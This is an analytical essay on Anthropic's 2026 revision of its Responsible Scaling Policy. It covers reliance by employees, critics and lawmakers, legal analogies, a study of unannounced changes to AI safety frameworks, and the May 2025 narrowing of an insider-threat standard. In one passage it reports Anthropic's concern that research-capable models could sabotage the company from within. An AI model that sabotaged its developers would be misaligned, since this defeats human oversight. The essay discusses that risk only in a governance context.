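Investors and customers have weaker cases. Thomas would not discuss fundraising, but he noted that Anthropic's first large funding round came well before the RSP. Later investors have probably made a great deal of money, so they could complain only that they had also wanted to buy safety. As for customers, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Even if she is right, it is hard to say what customers lost in February 2026, because Anthropic kept the safeguards already built into its products.

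Critics who held back have the most interesting claim. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, published *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the public campaign for a pause in AI development but thought it lacked a coherent policy. He urged its supporters to back policies like the RSP. If some did, they were doing what someone involved in making the promise had asked, which is close to the situation section 90 describes. Mowshowitz says many people worried about AI saw the policy as a de facto compromise, in which they could accept continued development because it would stop if safeguards were not ready.

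Those critics can't get the time back. Karnofsky himself writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that companies introduced such policies when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. But nobody knows how much the critics would have achieved with that time. Habryka estimates that around 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into testing models for dangerous abilities and promoting conditional commitments. Karnofsky replied that interest in testing came before the idea of such commitments and had other benefits. A member of METR's staff added that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety, but another commenter listed more than a dozen who had been active in the field in some way. People can agree that a promise affected a whole field without being able to measure how much, which is the difficulty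 Alito described in *Dobbs*.

Legislators are a similar case. Thomas says the early RSP was meant to show that such commitments worked, so that governments would be more likely to turn them into law. California and New York later required safety frameworks, so lawmakers got something from the experiment. We can only guess whether they would otherwise have passed stricter laws. Karnofsky has observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, a company that drops a practice may also make it harder for lawmakers to require it of others.

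Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have never heard of the RSP or acted on it, so an analysis of reliance hardly counts them, even though they are the largest group with something at stake. They still have an interest in the safeguard itself, and a company should weigh that interest when it asks whether the danger is real. A lack of reliance is therefore never a reason to drop a safeguard.

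### What Anthropic's staff told people

The argument over the RSP repeats an older one. In Anthropic's early years, many people in AI safety believed that it had promised not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning that it would study powerful models without being the first to build them. By 2026 its models were at the frontier. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees assured him the company would not push the frontier, as a reason to worry less about it. Mowshowitz had the same impression. He says that Anthropic should have known people were making major life decisions because of that impression, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them.

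Habryka concedes that the evidence for this older promise is largely private. The philosopher Robert Long suggested that the promise did not strictly follow from Anthropic's official position, but that the company gave a strong impression of having made it and benefited from that impression. Under the *Janus* approach, one could argue that anyone who saw this promise fade had warning that the next one might too.

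That argument is weak because staff apparently offered the RSP as the firmer promise. Habryka says he asked many employees about the frontier assurance, and in almost every conversation they contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold them to. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

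These are one man's recollections of private conversations, and he is an opponent of the company. The best public evidence is a 2023 exchange that Mowshowitz quotes. A critic had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP" and that the "conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear." He then quoted the pause commitment and said he was disappointed by such lazy criticism.

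In 2026 Hubinger denied that this was a promise about the future. He said he had been answering someone who thought the conditions were unclear, not someone who feared Anthropic might change them. Thomas also thinks people have taken the comment out of context, though he expects staff did sometimes use the policy to dismiss critics. Habryka replies that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which depends on whether its leaders would keep the rule when it mattered.

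Habryka's argument is stronger. Someone who asks what a company will do wants to know more than what its current document requires, and a reader would naturally have taken Hubinger's answer as reassurance about both. But there is little reason to think Hubinger was insincere. In the same discussion, he thought there was a reasonable chance the security requirements would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka doubted it because he thought the company could complete its list of security measures whenever it wanted, and he set up a prediction market on the question.

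Habryka's scepticism also complicates his complaint, because people who never believed a promise can't have relied on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest belief in the policy. Such critics can fairly say they were right, but the people who lost something were those who did believe the policy, and few of them have come forward.

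Karnofsky makes a similar point in Anthropic's defence. He thinks there is probably some truth in the claims of reliance, but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. He also says Anthropic could always revise the policy. Yet he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Habryka exempts Karnofsky from criticism because Karnofsky had always described such policies to him as something looser.

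Thomas concedes more, saying that Anthropic's general tone, much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and includes himself among those who acted poorly. But he denies that Anthropic secretly decided to stop treating the commitments as firm. He says that no version of the policy explained exactly what a "commitment" was, and that staff worked from the drafters' intentions and "something-like-case-law". A current employee and a leading critic agree that staff overstated how firm the policy was, so it is reasonable to accept that they did.

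### Whether a right to revise defeats reliance

Anthropic can still argue that readers knew the policy could change, since the first page of the 2023 RSP called it a framework "that will evolve over time". But the same sentence says the policy "seeks to establish clear expectations and accountability", and a company can't ask people to form clear expectations and then tell them they should have had none.

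American courts have faced this problem in employment law, because companies often write policies for their staff and reserve the right to change them. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that employees could enforce a promise of job security in a company manual unless the manual contained a clear and prominent disclaimer, so a disclaimer in small print would not be enough.

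*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) is even closer to the RSP. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other jobs if it eliminated theirs, and would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April to compete better. It did not claim that such a change had occurred. The Supreme Court of California held that a company may end a policy of indefinite length, even one with such a condition, if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned.

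These cases suggest that a right to revise the RSP defeats some kinds of reliance on it but not others. Readers of the 2023 text should have expected it to change eventually, but they could reasonably expect the changes to be of the kind Anthropic had described. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying its tests. It put the pause commitment in bold on the second page and did not mention a substantial loosening until the tenth, where it limited the idea to an extreme emergency.

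The first version of Anthropic's policy gave less warning than Karnofsky suggests. He says that Anthropic always had language warning that it might revise away key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the first version's emergency clause was not about ordinary competitors with weaker policies, and Anthropic said in a footnote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The broader clause about competitors was added in version 2.0 in October 2024, so people who relied on the policy after that had more warning than those who joined or held back in its first year.

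Conduct can also restore reliance that the wording had weakened. If a bank's terms let it close an account at any time, but its manager assures a worried customer that it never would, the customer has a stronger complaint if the bank closes the account. Habryka's account, Hubinger's comments and Thomas's concession all suggest that Anthropic's staff gave such assurances. Someone who asked an employee about the pause and received a confident answer has a much stronger claim than the modest one held by someone who had only read the policy.

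Anthropic's position is weakest for the last year of the old policy. Thomas says many staff could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Yet in version 2.2, published in May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Janus*, the Court had at least published its doubts, so unions could read them before signing another contract. Someone deciding in the summer of 2025 whether to join Anthropic could read only the old promise, while many employees knew Anthropic might drop it.

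This doesn't mean a court would have ordered Anthropic to keep the pause commitment. The company made the promise to nobody in particular and openly kept the power to amend it, and it would be difficult to prove what any one person lost. But a company that wants people to trust its next commitment should do more than the law requires.

### What reliance should change

Even Anthropic's critics seldom argue that reliance should have settled the decision. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its old commitments purely because it had made them, if doing so meant a pause that made no sense. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he would still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

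This seems right, because most of the people a safety rule exists to protect never relied on it. An employee's disappointment is a poor reason to keep a rule that has become dangerous, and a rule that is still needed should be kept whether or not anyone relied on it. A company can also usually make up for broken expectations without keeping the rule. Pacific Bell, for example, gave its managers about six months' warning and offered better pensions to those who stayed.

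Reliance should occasionally decide the matter. Suppose a legislature drops a bill because a company has promised to do what the bill would have required. If the company then abandons the promise, the public has neither the law nor the safeguard. The company should keep its promise at least until the legislature has had a fair chance to take up the bill again.

In more ordinary cases, reliance should affect how much warning the company gives people and what it does for them afterwards. Anthropic's record on warning is mixed. By Thomas's account, staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months, but outsiders saw the new policy only when it took effect. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the promise before any model had triggered a pause under the higher thresholds. Mowshowitz thanks the company for this and says that openly dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently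 breaking it later.

What a company owes people after revising a commitment depends on what they gave up by relying on it. An employee who joined because of the pause commitment could reasonably ask to leave without losing shares that were about to vest. Recruiters should tell candidates about any major revision under discussion, in confidence if necessary. A critic whom staff dismissed in 2023 can't recover the lost time, but the company could acknowledge that the critic was right, as Thomas partly did. And a company that argued for voluntary commitments instead of regulation should be willing to support a law that serves the same purpose. That would come closest to replacing what legislators and campaigners gave up, and would also protect the public.

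### Legal protection for people who rely on public statements

The law already protects some of this reliance. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on the statement.

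The agency has used this power against a company that revised its own policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that the retroactive change was unfair and that renting out the data despite the original promise was deceptive. Gateway settled and had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Habryka compared the RSP to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its policy and shares them. The comparison is only partly fair, since Gateway's customers had already handed over their data, while Anthropic's new policy governs models it had yet to build. An employee who has already given the company two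 years of work is more like Gateway's customers.

The FTC is now investigating AI companies' safety practices. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency demanded documents from both companies as a consumer protection matter, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The inquiry appears to be about incidents and safeguards rather than the rewriting of the RSP. Still, if a company tells customers that it has a safeguard and an incident shows that it did not, the FTC can pursue that kind of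 discrepancy.

Investors gained stronger protection when Anthropic became a public company. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Under US securities law, shareholders can sue over a false or misleading public statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. They normally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, but buyers do not have to prove this if the false statement was in the documents for a share offering. Shareholders also do not need to have read the statement themselves, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that buyers in an efficient market rely on public information through the share price.

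Safety claims can fall under these rules. The coal company Massey Energy had repeatedly told investors that safety was its first priority and that its accident record was better than the industry's. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, and after a judge allowed the case to proceed, they received a $265 million settlement.

Securities law would not have stopped Anthropic from revising the RSP. A company that makes a promise intending to keep it and later changes its mind has not committed fraud, and anyone who bought shares in November could read version 3.4 first. For shareholders, the important question is whether Anthropic describes its current policy accurately. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company answered a departing researcher's criticism before the listing by pointing to its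 testing and to the RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. That description is true of version 3.4 only in limited circumstances, so Anthropic would be wise to mention the limits whenever it cites the policy as evidence of safety.

These laws best protect customers and shareholders, who have some of the weakest evidence that they relied on the old RSP. Employees might be able to use promissory estoppel if they could prove a specific promise and a specific loss. Critics who held back have almost no legal remedy. The laws may also discourage clear promises. Courts often dismiss vague boasts about caring for safety as something no reasonable investor would rely on, but if a company states exactly when it will pause, a future plaintiff can quote that statement.

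## Explaining and timing a revision

A company that changes a safety commitment should say that it is doing so, list what it has changed, give its reasons, and allow people time to respond before the change takes effect. If it doesn't announce the change, people who relied on the old commitment may not know to adjust, and nobody can check the company's reasons.

The admission has almost no downside, but companies still blur it. On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic called the revision "minor updates clarifying" its thresholds in its public version history and announced a new commitment to reconsider them regularly, without mentioning the promise this replaced. The changelog at the back of the policy did mention it. Two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its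 Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The outlet then had to add that a document linked from the version history discussed the change. Anyone who read only the summary in the version history would have thought that Anthropic had added a commitment and removed none.

### How to measure a silent revision

Zhu has tried to measure how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks from the twelve developers that have one, along with whatever each developer published about each revision, such as a changelog, an announcement post, or a "redline" (a copy of the text with every edit marked). Zhu then traced each commitment across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 entries. Any statement that the company will do something counts as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or only "may".

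Each entry first gets an outcome: the commitment was kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

The next step is to decide whether the edit is material, meaning it changes what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength isn't. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the list then defines what the rule covers, but not if it begins with "for example".

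Finally, Zhu asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. If the account does neither, the change is silent. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", but a reader couldn't tell from this that the discussions may become less frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

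If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, and *M* is their total, the silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

For example, Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The share of unannounced changes is 67 percent under the strict rate, which includes partially announced changes, and 31 percent under the lenient rate, which doesn't.

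Anthropic's account of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words, about three times as long as any other in the study. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened the commitments it had made on its own, so Zhu counts the end of the general pause commitment as announced. But Anthropic did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. It also did not connect the disappearance of its security audit commitments with the separate compliance document, where a version of them survives.

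Only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 remained without a material change. This is compatible with Williams and Freund's finding that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, because Zhu compares texts, and a company can delete a promise and still do what it had promised.

In one coding, Zhu matches the original 2023 pause commitment to a passage in version 2.0, from October 2024, in which the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and finds nothing in the changelog that identified the change. The coding is debatable, because Anthropic said in that changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 also still included a promise to pause the training of comparable models until the security standard was in place. It seems fair to say that Anthropic narrowed the pause quietly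 in 2024 and openly gave up the general promise in 2026.

### What the study found

Developers published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four are all from xAI, which published none. Of the 392 material changes in the eight pairs with an account, 252 (64 percent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one. The difference is 134 partially announced changes, about a third of the total, for which the company pointed to the general area and left readers to find the change themselves. The strict rate ranged from 48 percent, for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, to 86 percent, for Microsoft's February 2026 revision.

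The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. The strict rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced.

Most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Across all twelve pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 commitments they materially changed, or 75 percent. This figure is easy to misreport because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, the share falls to 48 percent of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 in April 2026. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, but a framework can have many weakened clauses and still be stricter overall.

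Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70 percent of them were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu connects this with an old idea from the study of organisations, that organisations tell outsiders what they are adding and say less about what they are loosening. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to hide, since the people who write a changelog may just be proud of the new parts.

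On the lenient reading, however, the gap almost disappears. Developers did not mention about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings at all, a difference that could easily be chance. So they seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings but describe them more vaguely. DeepMind, for example, called its thresholds "sharpened" after removing a number from one of them.

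Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned (a correlation of −0.58). The correlation with length in words was much weaker (−0.24), and eight pairs are too few to be confident about either. A redline leaves fewer changes unmentioned almost by definition. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it made five material changes by Zhu's count, and the redline marked all five. Readers with only the version history and changelog would have missed one and been unable to tell what had happened to another. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

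A company can also edit a framework without announcing a revision. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced while keeping the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spellings. But in March 2025 Meta replaced the framework it had published in February, and the new copy, still labeled "version 1.1", no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones.

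### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded any of it. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis about the results, settled the doubtful cases. Claude models then repeated the coding three times and recoded 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

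Those two models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced. On the same sample, the two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, and Zhu's was 58.

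The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that developers leave more than half of their material changes at least partly unidentified is therefore fairly solid, but the 30 percent figure could change again if another reader reviewed the entries.

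Models from one family may also make the same misreadings, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The results don't obviously favour Anthropic, whose two revisions came out at 56 and 67 percent, but a human coder with no stake in the results would be a better check. Nobody has run the same test on banks or drug companies, so we can't tell whether 64 percent is unusually bad.

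Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without a formula. They found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. For example, DeepMind's version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" where the previous version named three councils that would oversee decisions. A company may have good reason to leave out the names of its committees if it often reorganises them, but it may also want more freedom to choose who decides. The text fits both explanations, and only the company can say which is right. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers also state the greatest risk they are willing to accept, so that later readers can see whether that limit has moved.

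### What the law requires

Two sets of rules already cover revisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law also forbids these companies to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

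The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute doesn't define a material modification, so a developer has to judge for itself whether a change requires an explanation. The timing requirement is also weak, because a developer can apparently change its framework first and publish the explanation up to 30 days later. By then it may have released a model under the new rules.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, calls for a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. Companies that sign must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. This deadline is shorter than California's, but the access is for the regulator, not the public. Signing is voluntary,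 and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company may withdraw its signature at any time.

Another gap arises because Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the Californian duty applies only to the framework, Anthropic can rewrite the policy without being legally required to justify each change. Zhu reports that the framework's changelog covers four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Readers therefore can't check the changelog against them.

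### Reasons or a list?

Zhu argues that lawmakers asked for the wrong document when they required a justification, because readers first need to know what changed in the framework. A company could satisfy California's requirement with an honest essay on its new approach to risk that omits half of the clauses it altered. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction in a form that anyone can check against the text, and would accept a redline.

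The evidence for this is decent. Anthropic gave many reasons in its account of version 3.0 but left two-thirds of the changes at least partly unidentified. The strict rate also didn't fall after the Californian law took effect in January 2026, going from 60 percent in the three revisions before to 67 percent in the five after. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and some of the later revisions may not have triggered the duty.

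The criticism applies less to the European code, which asks companies to describe "how" a framework has changed as well as why. The AI Office could interpret that as requiring a list of changes, which would need no new legislation. It already receives every update, so it could also calculate the silent revision rate itself.

A list has its own weaknesses. Readers could miss the most important change among 86 entries. A redline marks a corrected comma as prominently as a deleted safeguard, and it doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens the commitment. For two of the five changes in version 3.1, Zhu found no statement of direction in anything Anthropic published. Companies would also be classifying their own edits, and would still be tempted to call a weakening a clarification. But readers would know the edit existed, so they could at least dispute the label.

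Lawmakers should ask for both a complete list of changes and the reasons for them, with the list first. Without the list, readers can't tell which changes the reasons leave out. Judges create a similar problem when they quietly overrule a precedent, explaining the new rule at length without admitting that it replaces an old one.

### The change of May 2025

A company can explain a change fully and still leave people little time to respond. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

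The notice was good by the measures above. Anthropic published a redline, stated the direction of the change and gave reasons. Its policy required it to update the public text before any change took effect. But Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" in the version history, and the footnote covered more people than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify, and Anthropic didn't say how many employees met it.

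The company argued that neither of the dangers behind the standard called for protection against these insiders. It worried more about people getting help with weapons by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one. It said the danger from models that could automate a junior AI researcher's work came mostly from the models sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

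An AI safety researcher outside the company published a detailed objection the day after the release. The critic guessed that a large share of technical staff might have access that put them outside the standard. This would also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critic also rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, since a less careful rival could use stolen weights to speed up its own work. Employees can judge their company's security by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Once the standard stops covering them, they lose an easy way to notice when it isn't being met.

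The timing made all this worse. The critic suspected that Anthropic had found that its security met the new standard but not the old one, because it otherwise had no obvious reason to change the text that week. If so, Anthropic may have been out of compliance before the change. The critic acknowledged that there were possible innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, and complained that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

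Anthropic had a reasonable case on the substance. When it announced the new protections, it said it had not yet determined that Opus 4 needed them and was applying them as a precaution. It said its approach involved more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also promised further work on the threat from sophisticated insiders. The critic agreed that a temporary lapse in security for this one model would not have been a disaster, and thought other companies' policies were mostly worse.

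One reader defended late changes more generally, replying to the critic that a company learns most about a risk as the decision approaches, so even an unbiased company will sometimes discover at the last minute that its rule is too strict. That is true, but a company that simply wants to ship its model will also reach the same conclusion at the last minute. The critic answered that companies publish these policies in advance partly so that other people can object in time, and that a late weakening should count against a company unless it explains the timing.

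The critic has the stronger case. Karnofsky plausibly explains that staff had disagreed about what the old wording required and the company chose the narrower reading. But he published this explanation nine months afterwards, and it doesn't establish whether Anthropic met the broader reading on 13 May. Anthropic could have answered the obvious questions with two more sentences in the changelog, saying why it was making the change that week and whether it had been meeting the old standard.

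### Announcing a rule for later cases only

Some courts have corrected a rule without changing it in the middle of a case. In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil & Refining* (1932), an oil company had shipped its goods across Montana at rates the state's railway commission had approved. The commission later decided that the rates were too high, and a 1921 Montana precedent allowed the oil company to recover the excess. Montana's highest court said that the precedent was wrong and that it would not follow it in future cases, but still applied the precedent to this shipment and made the railway pay.

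The railway complained that it had lost under a rule the state court had just rejected. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court, replied that the federal constitution "has no voice upon the subject". A state could choose whether its courts' new rules applied to past events or only to later ones. Lawyers call the second option prospective overruling.

The US Supreme Court used versions of this technique for several decades and then largely gave it up for federal law. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it applies a new federal rule to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open. One objection to prospective overruling is that it makes judges look like legislators. Another is that few people would pay to challenge a bad precedent if they would still lose their own case under it.

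For AI companies, the second objection becomes an advantage. If a loosened rule applied only to models whose safety testing had not yet begun, a company would gain nothing from weakening a standard just before a release, so it would have less reason to rush the change. Critics would also have until the next model to respond. In May 2025, this would have meant protecting Opus 4 under the old insider standard and using the narrower one for its successor.

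Following the old rule once more may be difficult. Anthropic might have had to restrict staff access or delay the release, and when employees disagree about what a rule means, it may not be clear how to follow it. The company could then publish the competing readings, say which one it is using for the current model, and wait a few weeks before release. An exception also makes sense if the old safeguard turns out to be harmful. A company should apply a stricter rule immediately, because people don't need a month's notice of better protection for a model.

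### A checklist for judging a revision notice

These questions apply to any notice that loosens a commitment. Two of Anthropic's revisions show how a notice can do well on some questions and badly on others.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company admit that it is loosening something? | Yes, though it called the revision minor | Yes, for the pause commitment |
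| Does it list every material change and its direction? | Yes, with a redline | No; Zhu counts 28 of 86 as fully announced |
| Does it give a reason for each weakening? | Yes, but not for the timing | At length for the main changes, but not for those it left out |
| Does it say whether it was meeting the old rule? | No | In part; two weeks earlier it had said its newest model was below the lower AI research threshold |
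| Could outsiders respond before the change took effect? | No | No |
| Did it avoid changing the rule for a model about to be released? | No | Mostly; no model had yet triggered a pause under the higher thresholds |
| Is the old text still online under its own version number? | Yes | Yes |

The last question matters because anyone with a word processor can make a redline in a few minutes if the company keeps its old versions online, even if the company hasn't published a redline itself.

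## What a revision does to trust

When a company drops a safety promise, people learn about both its judgement and how reliably it keeps its promises, and their opinion of one can rise while their opinion of the other falls. A company that keeps a foolish promise at great expense looks like a poor judge of risk, but people have good reason to believe its next promise. If it drops the promise as soon as it sees the mistake, they may think better of its judgement but rely less on its word.

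Arguments about version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP often mixed these up. The commentator 1a3orn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that critics of the change mostly talked about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka replied that both were right. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. This is an admission of poor judgement, which is forgivable because political forecasts are often wrong. But it leaves open what Anthropic will do with its current promises if its next forecast fails too.

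### A worked example

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much a revision should lower trust in a company's word. Suppose a company is either "bound", meaning that it gives up a promise only for a strong reason, or "loose", meaning that it gives one up whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. An observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is bound, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, tells the observer how to change those odds after a revision:

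new odds = old odds × (chance that a bound company makes this revision ÷ chance that a loose one does)

Suppose the company said from the start that it would drop the promise if an independent study gave a certain result, and the study, which anyone can read, gives that result. Suppose also that a bound company had a 20 percent chance of making such a revision and a loose one had a 25 percent chance, since a loose company will also use a good excuse when it has one. The ratio of these chances is 0.8, so the odds that the company is bound fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the observer's belief that it is bound falls from 60 to 55 percent.

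The company might instead make the same edit for a reason it never mentioned before, based on evidence only its staff can see. A bound company would rarely do this (say 3 percent), but a loose one often would (30 percent). The ratio is 0.1, so the odds fall to 0.15 and the belief to 13 percent. If the reason is checkable or named in advance, but not both, the assumed chances are 10 and 30 percent. The table shows the results for observers with different starting beliefs.

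| Belief that the company is bound, before the revision | After: reason checkable and named in advance | After: only one of the two | After: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 60% | 55% | 33% | 13% |
| 90% | 88% | 75% | 47% |

Version 3.0 is probably closest to the middle column. Anthropic had warned in the policy since 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The only justification was that the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first, a case the old clause didn't cover. Outsiders can check some of the company's other reasons, such as the state of regulation, but they can't see most of its test results.

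### Experiments on leaders who back down

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in foreign policy, where a leader who threatens another country and then does nothing may lose support at home. They call this loss an "audience cost". *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) measured it with survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the US president stayed out from the start, and in others the president threatened to intervene and then didn't. Respondents judged the president more harshly after the empty threat. This held across a wide range of conditions, and the penalty was larger the further the president escalated before backing down.

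Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that 72 percent of Tomz's respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. The figure drops to 61 percent without those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation. So more people objected to the inconsistency than to the bad judgement. But most of them were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty for its own sake.

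Levy and colleagues' experiment, published in 2015, is more useful for thinking about a pause commitment because it also covered promises to hold back. They randomly assigned 2,226 people to six groups of about 370 and gave them Tomz's scenario. In three groups the president threatened to send troops, and in the other three he promised to stay out. Within each set of three, the president then kept his word, reversed course, or reversed course and cited new information.

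The president lost support for reversing in either direction, but lost more for failing to carry out a threat than for intervening after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues also found, as Levendusky and Horowitz had in 2012, that citing new information softens the penalty for backing down. Respondents even rewarded a president who abandoned a threat and cited new information. Citing new information helped less when the president had promised to stay out and then intervened. One possible explanation is that people welcome any reason to avoid a war but are less willing to accept a reason for starting one.

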